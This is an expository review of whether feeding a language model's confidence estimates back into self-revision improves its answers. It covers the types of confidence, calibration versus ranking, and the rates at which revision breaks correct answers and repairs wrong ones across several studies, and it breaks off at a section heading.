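# Does feeding a model's own confidence back into revision improve its answers?

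## The revision loop and the kinds of confidence that can enter it

In confidence-guided revision, a language model answers a question, the model or a program around it estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate influences whether or how the model answers again. Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token from a probability distribution over possible continuations. They make mistakes in fluent prose, and a second pass takes only another prompt, so having a model check its own work is appealing. But a model that reconsiders every answer may change correct ones. A good confidence signal should direct the second pass to the answers most likely to be wrong. Whether it does depends on the kind of confidence used and how it enters the loop.

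### One question, two answers

An example prompt in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) contains the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" and five candidate answers of the kind a model might produce: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The correct answer is Jefferson. Suppose a model first answers Monroe. A program compares that answer with the five candidates, finds one match, and records a confidence of 0.2.

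The program then assembles a revision prompt. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) builds this prompt from the original question, the previous answer and an instruction to refine it. In a confidence-guided version, the program adds the 0.2 confidence score to the prompt or uses it to decide whether to send the prompt. The model then writes a revised answer. Changing Adams to the correct answer, Jefferson, is a recovery, and the reverse is a harmful flip.

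In this arrangement, the model receives its first attempt only as text. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model typically has no explicit way to distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied. Asking it to revise its own answer is therefore close to asking it to revise an answer from any other source.

### Self-Refine and what it left open

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early form of the loop. A single model, given a different prompt for each step, writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments. It repeats the commenting and rewriting for up to four rounds and can see the earlier drafts and comments throughout. The feedback prompt asks for specific, actionable comments. For example, given code that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model points out that the loop is slow and that a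 formula exists, then rewrites the function to use n(n+1)/2.

The gains were large on tasks of style. GPT-4's score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, with GPT-4 also judging which response was better, and its score for rewriting a passage with the opposite sentiment rose from 3.8 to 36.2. Its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of detecting errors in mathematics, where a chain of reasoning can look consistent and still contain one wrong operation. ChatGPT responded to 94% of the mathematics answers by saying that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on mathematics exceeded five points.

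Some of the large gains are also in doubt. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found that Self-Refine had used poor prompts for some of the first drafts, including examples with wrong labels, but proper prompts for the revisions. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran one of the tasks, in which the model must work a long list of given concepts into its text, and put the full requirements into the first prompt. The first draft then scored 81.8, and the revision loop lowered the score to 75.1.

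### Revision with and without outside help

Huang and colleagues introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for the case in which a model revises its answer with no new evidence, no tool result and no label marking the answer as right or wrong. In several earlier experiments, the program had checked each answer against the answer key and stopped revising as soon as it was correct, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of revision.

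Tools are a more legitimate form of help. A code interpreter can run a program and return the error message, and a search engine can return a page that contradicts the answer. Kamoi and colleagues accept that revision works when such feedback is reliable. But they caution that if only the second pass may use the search engine, the improvement may show only that search helps, since the first pass could have used it too.

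Intrinsic self-correction can still help, and the 2023 results describe old models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that revision removed an average of about 66% of the errors in Boolean satisfiability puzzles, where a model can check a proposed solution by substituting it back into the formula. Gains on other tasks were smaller and less consistent. This pattern fits the earlier diagnosis, since on most tasks an unaided model lacks a way to know which answers need changing. Confidence estimates are meant to supply that knowledge. They come only from the model's own outputs, so revision that uses them still counts as intrinsic.

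### Four sources of confidence

The kind of confidence that takes the least computation to obtain is token-probability confidence, which is based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) gives the two usual formulas. If an answer has L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, the sequence probability is their product, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L, and the length-normalised version is the L-th root of that product. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a sequence probability of 0.72 and a length-normalised score of about 0.85. Taking the root removes the product's automatic penalty on long answers.

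A second approach is to ask the question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure agreement. The simplest score is the share of samples that match the answer being scored, which is how Monroe got 0.2. A common refinement groups samples that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. The entropy is zero when all the samples agree and grows as they disagree more. Measuring agreement requires a full generation for every sample, and it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

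The model can also evaluate its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a score called P(True), which they obtain by showing the model a question and a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reading off the probability the model assigns to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability tended to be near 50% regardless of the answer. It became more informative when the prompt also listed several other answers the model had sampled, and worked examples improved its calibration.

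Verbalised confidence is what the model states in its output. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a widely copied prompt that asks for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its previous answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Collecting verbalised confidence doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. However, models are known to overstate their confidence, and according to work reviewed in *Position* (2026), this can get worse after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs.

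### Calibration, and why ranking is a separate matter

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Ranking is whether the model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose it gives ten answers with 50% confidence each, and five are right. It is well calibrated on those answers, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

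| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

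ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

All ten answers fall into the top bin. Their average confidence is 0.945 and their accuracy is 0.5, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.445, which is very high.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 23 of them, and the two exceptions both involve the wrong answer at 0.96. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92, which is excellent. A model that states 0.5 for all ten answers shows the opposite pattern, with an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to revisit.

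Real models show a milder form of the first case. Across five open models and four question sets, Kim and Kang found that verbalised confidence ranked answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.702, but had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.433.

No source of confidence is best in every setting. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) compared many scores on multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. The probability of the answer's first token reached an average AUROC of 0.740, against 0.708 for the entropy of ten samples, and took a fraction of the computation. Self-examination prompts did worse overall. On difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement among samples correlated slightly better with correctness than verbalised confidence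 or P(True) did, but it used only 50 questions, so the differences could easily be due to chance. A model's activations may also predict correctness better than the confidence it states. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence and 0.805 for a classifier reading the activations.

Even a token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, and the AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Anyone who wants to feed a token probability back to the model therefore has to choose which preceding text to use when computing it.

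### Four ways confidence can act on revision

The simplest intervention is to instruct the model, in the revision prompt, to keep its answer if it is confident and change it otherwise. The prompt includes no confidence value, so the model has to assess its own confidence, and an observer cannot see directly whether it did.

Scalar feedback puts a confidence value in the prompt, such as "your confidence in this answer was 0.93". Grace and Wang tried giving audio-language models their own uncertainty scores this way. The model must interpret the number, so calibration matters a good deal. In the invented example, 0.93 belongs to a wrong answer and is low for that model, but a reader unfamiliar with the model's usual scores will take it as a sign that the answer is right, and the model may well do the same.

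Structured feedback identifies what is doubtful and why, with or without a number. If the initial answer is Monroe, the feedback might be that he was certainly an early president but that his place in the order is uncertain. Unlike a score of 0.2 alone, this shows the model what to check when it revises. Self-Refine's comments have this form, but they list faults and suggestions without a measure of confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan briefly describe Agentic UQ, a method for systems that act over many steps, which uses the model's verbalised uncertainty to guide its memory and reflection.

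A gate decides whether to use a revision without involving the model, which never has to see its confidence value. In Zhang's notation, a rule g takes the initial answer y₀ and its confidence features and outputs 1 or 0; the system returns the revised answer y₁ if g = 1 and keeps y₀ if g = 0. Only the order of the scores matters, so poor calibration does no harm as long as someone sets the threshold on that model's own answers. In the invented example, a gate that revises answers scored below 0.935 selects four of the five wrong answers and none of the right ones, while a seemingly sensible threshold of 0.5 selects nothing. But good ranking does not guarantee a good gate. Zhang observes that detecting a wrong answer is a different task from predicting whether revision will help, because a doubtful answer may stay wrong after another pass.

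### The re-ask control

Asking a model to answer again can change its accuracy, even if the prompt doesn't include its confidence. Measuring the effect of the confidence value therefore requires a re-ask control, which is a run with the same revision prompt but without the value. Suppose a model scores 80% on its initial answers, 77% after a revision prompt that includes its confidence, and 74% after the same prompt without it. Asking again lowered accuracy by six points, and including the confidence value recovered three of them. Comparing only the first two scores would wrongly suggest that the confidence value did harm.

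Simply asking a model again changes enough answers to matter. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six modest-sized open models on seven question sets. A plain request to double-check the answer, with no hint about what it should be, turned 10.3% of correct answers wrong and 7.6% of wrong answers correct. When they replaced the request with six neutral lines, such as a reminder to review the question carefully, the share of correct answers that turned wrong rose to 19.7%. A confidence message also adds text, so part of its effect may have nothing to do with confidence. A stricter control would keep the message's wording but replace the confidence number with one taken at random from another question.

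Self-Refine included an early version of this comparison. ChatGPT's initial code met the optimisation target in 23.9% of cases. Repeated refinement without feedback raised this to 24.8%, and refinement with the model's own specific feedback raised it to 27.5%, so about a quarter of the gain came from the extra attempts. In other settings, asking again barely helps. *Think2Listen* (2026) returned to audio questions that a model had answered wrongly and gave it better descriptions of the recordings. The model then corrected 38.7% of its wrong answers on one benchmark and 37.5% on another. When it tried again with the original descriptions, it corrected none on the first and 4.2% on the second. The better descriptions were new evidence, so this was not intrinsic self-correction, but the control shows that nearly all of the improvement came from the new feedback.

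The control must also keep the wording of the revision request the same, because wording alone can change the result. Zhang held the initial answers of 11 models fixed and varied only the instruction to revise. When the instruction encouraged switching more forcefully, the added changes from right to wrong outnumbered the added changes from wrong to right. A gate, which uses confidence to decide which answers to revise, needs a control that revises every answer, since the gate can beat the initial answers merely because revision helps that model on that task.

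## How often revision breaks correct answers and repairs wrong ones

A confidence signal can improve revision by keeping a model from changing correct answers to wrong ones or by helping it correct more wrong answers. How much it can help depends on how often the model makes each kind of change without the signal.

### The arithmetic of a second pass

An answer that stays correct or stays wrong leaves accuracy unchanged, so only harmful flips and recoveries matter. The harm rate, h, is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. The recovery rate, r, is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. If a is the initial accuracy, revision repairs a fraction (1 − a) × r of all the answers and breaks a fraction a × h, so:

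change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this equation is exact bookkeeping and assumes nothing about how models behave. Setting the change to zero gives r = a × (r + h), and therefore:

break-even accuracy = r / (r + h)

Revision raises accuracy if the model starts below this value and lowers it if the model starts above.

In one of Zhang's results, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, first answered 230 of the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test correctly and 1,089 wrongly. Revision corrected 381 of the wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and broke 44 of the correct ones, a harm rate of 19.1%. The equation gives 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191, a gain of about 25.5 percentage points, which raised the model's accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%.

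The break-even accuracy for these rates is about 65%. A model with the same rates that started at 80% accuracy would gain 0.2 × 0.350, or 7 points, and lose 0.8 × 0.191, or 15 points, ending about 8 points lower. In practice, a model that solved 80% of the problems would probably have different rates, since its remaining errors would be on harder questions.

For a given harm rate, the repair rate needed for a gain rises steeply with initial accuracy. Reitich rewrites the condition for a gain as r > h × a/(1 − a), where r is the repair rate, h is the harm rate and a is the initial accuracy. The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 at an initial accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the model repairs every error.

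Many experiments report only accuracy before and after revision, which leaves the harm and recovery rates uncertain. In a 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's correct answers on 200 GSM8K questions fell from 191 to 183 after revision. Reitich points out that revision must have broken eight more answers than it repaired, and that only nine were wrong to begin with. Revision therefore broke between 8 and 17 correct answers, a harm rate of 4% to 9%, and could have repaired anywhere from none to all of the nine wrong ones.

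If both rates stay constant over repeated revision, each round multiplies the distance between the current accuracy and the break-even accuracy by 1 − r − h. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) expresses this as Acc_t = Upp − α^t × (Upp − Acc_0), where Acc_t is the accuracy after t rounds, Upp is the break-even accuracy it approaches, and α is 1 − r − h. With Llama-3.1-8B's rates, accuracy would rise from 17% to 43%, then to about 55%, and level off near 65%, while a model that started at 80% would fall towards the same 65%.

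### Rates across 29 open models

Zhang measured these transitions for intrinsic self-correction by 29 models with publicly available weights. The tests were GSM8K; BoolQ, which has 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages; and Corr2Cause, which has 2,246 questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Some combinations are missing, which leaves 82 model-test pairs.

Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 pairs on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 losses were smaller than one percentage point, and the largest gain was 1.7 points. Zhang gives full transition counts for six representative pairs, and the break-even accuracies below are calculated from those counts.

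| Model | Test | Harmful flips | Recoveries | Initial accuracy | Break-even accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 40 of 2,807 (1.4%) | 96 of 463 (20.7%) | 85.8% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 89.3% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 17.4% | 65% | +25.5 |
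| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 79.5% | 92% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 50 of 1,496 (3.3%) | 301 of 750 (40.1%) | 66.6% | 92% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 49 of 1,441 (3.4%) | 213 of 805 (26.5%) | 64.2% | 89% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their errors, 35.0%. The larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, broke a much smaller share of its correct answers but still lost accuracy, because it started with eight times as many correct answers as wrong ones. These figures are the baseline for judging confidence feedback. A perfect signal that kept Llama-3.1-70B from breaking any correct answers and preserved all its repairs would turn a 1.1-point loss into a 3.7-point gain. Zhang tested gates that attempt this, with mixed results.

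Accuracy collapsed for a few pairs. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, so revision must have turned at least 66% of its correct answers wrong. Its final score is well below what guessing would give on yes/no questions, so weak reasoning is an unlikely explanation. A fault in the output format may be responsible, because Zhang counts an answer as wrong when the program cannot extract it.

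Zhang's own checks show how much the results depend on the extraction rules. In some GSM8K runs, the model had to write KEEP or CHANGE before its final answer. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy after revision was 37.1% when scored by its KEEP and CHANGE decisions, but 0.0% when scored by the answers extracted directly from the revised text. Olmo-3-7B had 533 correct answers both before and after revision, with no flips in either direction, but the program had kept the initial answer by default in 432 cases where the model made no explicit decision.

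Truncated reasoning is another problem. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was trained to reason at length before answering, had 27 recoveries and 31 harmful flips on GSM8K. But it hit its limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens on 650 of the 1,319 initial answers and 546 of the revised ones, and the program then asked for a short final answer. Some of its flips were changes between two interrupted attempts. Zhang could check only two of the 82 pairs against complete individual records, and settings varied between runs, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single row.

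### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats self-correction as two separate abilities. Its Confidence Level is the chance that a correct initial answer stays correct, or one minus the harm rate. Its Critique Score is the recovery rate. The name "Confidence Level" is slightly misleading, since the measure doesn't involve any estimate of whether an answer is right.

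They estimated both rates from repeated samples on open-ended tasks. On multiple-choice questions, they could use the open models' probabilities directly. They presented each possible answer as the model's previous answer, recorded the probability that the model would then choose the correct one, and weighted the wrong options by how likely the model was to choose them at first. This method can estimate a recovery rate even on questions the model usually gets right.

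Across 11 models and six tests, most models were much better at keeping correct answers than at fixing wrong ones, but the rates varied. On BoolQ, Deepseek-7B-Chat kept 98.8% of its correct answers and fixed 1.2% of its wrong ones, so revision had almost no effect. GLM4-9B-Chat kept 77.1% and fixed 45.5%, which raised its accuracy from 61.1% to 64.8%. Models from the same series tended to have similar rates, and Yang and colleagues suggest that similar training data may be the reason.

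Yang and colleagues' BoolQ results look better than Zhang's, with gains for eight of 11 models, partly because their models started with lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 58.8% to 60.9% in their experiment and fell from 80.8% to 72.3% in Zhang's. For this model, Yang and colleagues measured a harm rate of 6.1% and a recovery rate of 13.8%. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy if the model starts above 69%, and the loss from Zhang's starting point would be about 2 points. The actual loss was 8.5 points, so the rest must come from other differences, such as the revision prompt.

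Yang and colleagues' GSM8K results cast doubt on some of Zhang's largest gains. They measured initial accuracies of 91.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 95.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, where Zhang measured 21.7% and 40.9%. Differences this large probably come from the prompt, the length limit or the way answers were extracted. Llama-3.1-8B's result is also odd. Its recovery rate on the problems it had just failed was 35.0%, twice its initial accuracy on the whole test, which would not normally happen if the second attempt were made under the same conditions. The second prompt must have supplied something the first lacked, perhaps more room to work or a clearer answer format, so the gain of 25.5 points is partly due to a poor first pass.

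Yang and colleagues then tried to change the balance between broken and repaired answers by varying the prompt for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The default prompt repeated the question. A reassuring prompt added "I think your answer is likely to be correct" and a request to refine the answer. A sceptical prompt contained the question "Are you sure?" and an instruction to reconsider. The table shows the average results across GSM8K, BoolQ and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the break-even accuracy implied by those averages.

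| Revision prompt | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question repeated | 9.1% | 29.3% | 76% |
| "Likely to be correct" | 3.8% | 14.6% | 79% |
| "Are you sure?" | 32.2% | 48.7% | 60% |

Reassuring prompts cut both the recovery rate and the harm rate by half or more, and sceptical prompts raised both, though not always equally. On GSM8K, the sceptical prompt raised the recovery rate by only 3 points, from 44.9% to 47.9%, but raised the harm rate by 14. With the model's initial accuracy of 71.0%, that turns a 7-point gain in accuracy from revision into a 2-point loss. Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept more of its answers, both right and wrong, when the examples showed a model keeping a right answer, and changed more of both when they showed a model fixing a wrong one.

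Each of these prompts gave the model the same message whether its answer was right or wrong. Confidence feedback may work better because it can vary the message from answer to answer. To avoid the trade-off, it has to discourage changes to right answers more than changes to wrong ones.

### Training a model to do both

Yang and colleagues also tried to improve both abilities through training. Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model a question and trains it to produce the correct answer. Their method, Confidence-and-Critique Improvement Tuning (CCT), also shows the model an earlier answer and trains it to repeat that answer if it is correct and replace it if it is wrong. For multiple-choice questions, a program can build these examples from an ordinary training set by inserting either the correct option or a random wrong one as the earlier answer.

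Models trained on only one kind of example treated right and wrong answers the same way. On BoolQ, a model trained only to keep right answers kept 99.1% of them and fixed 1.0% of the wrong ones. A model trained only to replace wrong answers fixed 98.9% of them and kept 1.3% of the right ones. It had learned to switch its answer between yes and no regardless of the question, and its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%.

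The mixture worked better. With ordinary fine-tuning, revision raised Llama2-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 63.6% to 63.8%. With CCT, revision raised it from 62.4% to 74.0%, and the model kept 83.7% of its right answers (against 75.8% with ordinary fine-tuning) and fixed 57.8% of its wrong ones (against 42.8%). On GSM8K, revision raised accuracy from 36.0% to 44.2% with CCT and from 39.3% to 40.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, CCT again gave higher final accuracy, but the model fixed a smaller share of its wrong answers (24.0% against 28.6%). CCT therefore improved both the keeping of right answers and the fixing of wrong ones on two of the three tests. On BoolQ, the best mixture had about 40% "keep" examples.

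These results show that training can change the trade-off seen under prompting. But Llama2-7B was already a weak model in 2024, and it was trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of questions as those in the test. A developer without labelled examples for a new task could not build such a training set.

### Tasks that reward a second pass

Stav and colleagues give transition counts for their five models on tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. Besides the Boolean satisfiability puzzles, they used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. They report each transition as a share of all questions. Dividing by the number of initially correct or wrong answers gives these ranges across the five models:

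| Test | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability puzzles | 0–6% | 50–100% |
| BBEH, open answers | 0.5–25% | 9–24% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 3–38% | 11–27% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27–77% | 10–19% |

Puzzle solutions are easy to check, which helps a model keep its right answers and find its wrong ones. Answers on the expert exam can't be checked this way. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 17 of its 22 correct answers there, a harm rate of 77%. Its accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, because it gave correct answers to 22 of the 178 questions it had missed. Guessing among nine options would also give about 11%, so many of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. At these rates, the break-even accuracy is only 14%, and revision would lower any accuracy above that.

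The same pattern appears within BBEH. Stav and colleagues asked two language models to score its 23 subtasks for how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the task needs. Gains from revision correlated with verifiability (0.65) and with the amount of reasoning needed (0.54). Revision gained 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and lost 4.3 points on film recommendations. However, part of the gain on BBEH may come from the prompts. The initial prompt was for a short answer in a fixed format, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. On Humanity's Last Exam, both prompts included a request for reasoning, and only two of the five gains were statistically significant.

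When a model cannot verify its answer, it may replace the answer rather than refine it. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue for several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7% of the time, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

Zhang's results suggest that the benefit of a second pass depends more on the task than on whether the model is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The audit included five models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. All five gained on GSM8K, by 1.6 to 6.5 points, and all five lost on BoolQ, by 0.1 to 3.0 points.

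In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and colleagues asked people and five language models to answer questions and then reconsider, seeing only the question and their previous answer. DeepSeek-R1 gained little, rising from 94.8% to 95.3% on four-option mathematics questions and falling from 53.6% to 52.0% on problems about time. In repeated runs on the mathematics questions, four of the five models showed no significant difference between revising and answering afresh, and the fifth did slightly worse when revising. All five did worse when they revised their guesses of a film review's star rating. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for two later models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. People improved on all three tasks, for example from 83.0% to 88.0% in mathematics.

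Tao and colleagues explain this with information theory, arguing that a previous answer contains no new information about the correct one, so rereading it cannot reduce a model's uncertainty. This seems too broad, because the people in the experiment had no new information either, and they improved. Models also do much better on satisfiability puzzles after checking their first solutions, even though each puzzle already contains everything needed to solve it. A second pass can add computation, which helps when the model uses it for a check that separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model merely answers again, the result is effectively another sample from the same distribution.

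### Whether stronger models repair fewer of their errors

A stronger model has fewer errors left, and those may be the hardest to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested this on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of three models at 94.0%, repaired 5 of its 30 errors, or 16.7%. GPT-3.5, at 66.4%, repaired 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku, at 70.4%, repaired 29.1%. Li proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make arithmetic mistakes that they can catch on review. When the models classified their own errors, GPT-3.5 labeled 62% of its errors as calculation mistakes, and DeepSeek labeled 22%.

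The evidence for a general rule is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. Other results are mixed. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Llama3-70B-Instruct started at 90.7% on GSM8K and repaired 48.1% of its errors, while Deepseek-7B-Chat started at 61.2% and repaired 5.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model Stav and colleagues tested on BBEH, had the lowest recovery rate on the open questions (9%) and nearly the highest on the multiple-choice ones (25%).

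Revision can stop helping a strong model even if it repairs errors as well as a weaker one does, because it has fewer wrong answers to repair and more correct ones to break. In Zhang's audit, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27% of its GSM8K errors and broke only 2.5% of its correct answers. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy if the model starts above about 91%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5% and ended with four fewer correct answers.

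Li also measured how often models noticed errors separately from how often they fixed them. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 10% as wrong and repaired 29%, so it must have fixed many errors by solving the problem again. Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model could score well on detection by rejecting everything. Three rounds raised GPT-3.5's repair rate to 68%, but the experiment could not show how many correct answers those rounds would have broken.

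Small models struggle to repair wrong answers even with much more help than a confidence score could provide. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) took questions that models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters had answered wrongly and showed each model its own reasoning and the correct answer. The model then wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and tried again with only the question and the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. The models retried only the questions they had answered wrongly, so revision could not break any correct answers and offset this gain. Even if a confidence signal identified every error, such models would still have to fix them.

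## Telling the model to keep an answer it is confident in

Telling a model to keep an answer it is confident in and change one it doubts requires no extra sampling or access to token probabilities. The best-known version is the If-or-Else prompt, which Li, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Confidence Matters* (2024). They were responding to Huang and colleagues' finding that intrinsic self-correction makes reasoning worse, a result they attributed to prompts that push the model to doubt itself.

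### The If-or-Else prompt and the critical prompt

The If-or-Else procedure uses up to three prompts. The first contains the question and asks for an explanation, with the final answer marked by ## symbols so that a program can find it. The second asks the model to review its answer and says, "If you are very confident about your answer, maintain your answer"; otherwise, the model should update it. If the two answers match, the procedure ends. If they differ, a third prompt points out the disagreement and asks the model to check the problem again and give the best answer. Li and colleagues treat a changed answer as a sign of low confidence, and the third prompt gives the model a chance to restore a correct answer that it abandoned during the review.

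They compared this with the critical prompt of Huang and colleagues, which also has three steps. After the initial answer, the second prompt is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that problems exist. The third asks the model to improve its answer based on those problems.

In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 20 playlists, each containing 300 ten-hour songs, would last 60,000 hours. After the critical prompt, it apologised, changed the song length to a more realistic three minutes, and answered 300 hours. After the If-or-Else prompt, it kept its original answer. The If-or-Else prompt sometimes failed, however. In a problem about the profit from renovating a house, the model abandoned a correct answer, perhaps because "increased the value by 150%" is easy to misread as "increased it to 150%".

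### The 100-question test

The argument for using confidence rests on a small experiment. Li and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 ten times on 100 GSM8K problems. They called the model confident on the 87 problems where its answers agreed across runs and unconfident on the other 13. They then had the model revise all its answers using a shortened critical prompt that asserted an error outright, beginning "There are some problems in your previous answer".

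| Questions | Initial accuracy | After critical revision |
|---|---|---|
| 87 with consistent answers | 82.75% | 77.35% |
| 13 with inconsistent answers | 27.69% | 39.23% |
| All 100 | 75.60% | 72.40% |

Revision hurt the first group and helped the second, so revising only the second group should beat both alternatives. Weighting each group by its size gives:

- no revision: 0.87 × 82.75 + 0.13 × 27.69 = 75.6%
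- everything revised: 0.87 × 77.35 + 0.13 × 39.23 = 72.4%
- only the 13 revised: 0.87 × 82.75 + 0.13 × 39.23 = 77.1%

Li and colleagues report 77.09% for the last policy. Leaving the consistent answers alone avoids a loss of 4.7 points and keeps a gain of 1.5 points.

That gain is small and rests on 13 questions. Of the 130 answers from ten runs on those questions, 36 were correct before revision and 51 after. Agreement also missed most of the errors. In a typical run, about 15 of the 87 consistent answers were wrong, compared with about nine of the 13 inconsistent ones. More importantly, the policy is a gate that uses agreement among samples. Its success shows that such a gate can help, but not that a model can do the same job when asked to consult its own confidence.

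Li and colleagues ran the If-or-Else prompt once on the same 100 questions, and accuracy rose from 75% to 80%. They counted the model as confident if it kept its answer and as unconfident if it changed it. The model kept its answer on 82 of the 87 questions with consistent answers. It changed its answer on the other five and on all 13 questions with inconsistent answers. They concluded that a model can assess its confidence in a single pass.

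This conclusion is partly circular, because a changed answer is not a report of confidence. If a model's answers to a question vary from run to run, its second answer will often differ from its first whatever the revision prompt contains, so asking again would produce much of the same overlap between inconsistent and changed answers. The model changed all 13 inconsistent answers, which is probably more than repetition alone would achieve. But the experiment had no control that only repeated the question, so we can't tell whether the confidence condition was responsible.

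A second test used GPT-4 and questions with many correct answers, such as naming a year that is divisible by 5 and is not a leap year. GPT-4 kept 64 of its 85 correct answers and only 3 of its 15 wrong ones, so it seemed to distinguish them well. However, the 100 prompts contained at most nine different questions, because the divisor was always a whole number from 2 to 10. A changed answer also may not reflect low confidence, since GPT-4 could simply have given another correct year.

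### Results on four models

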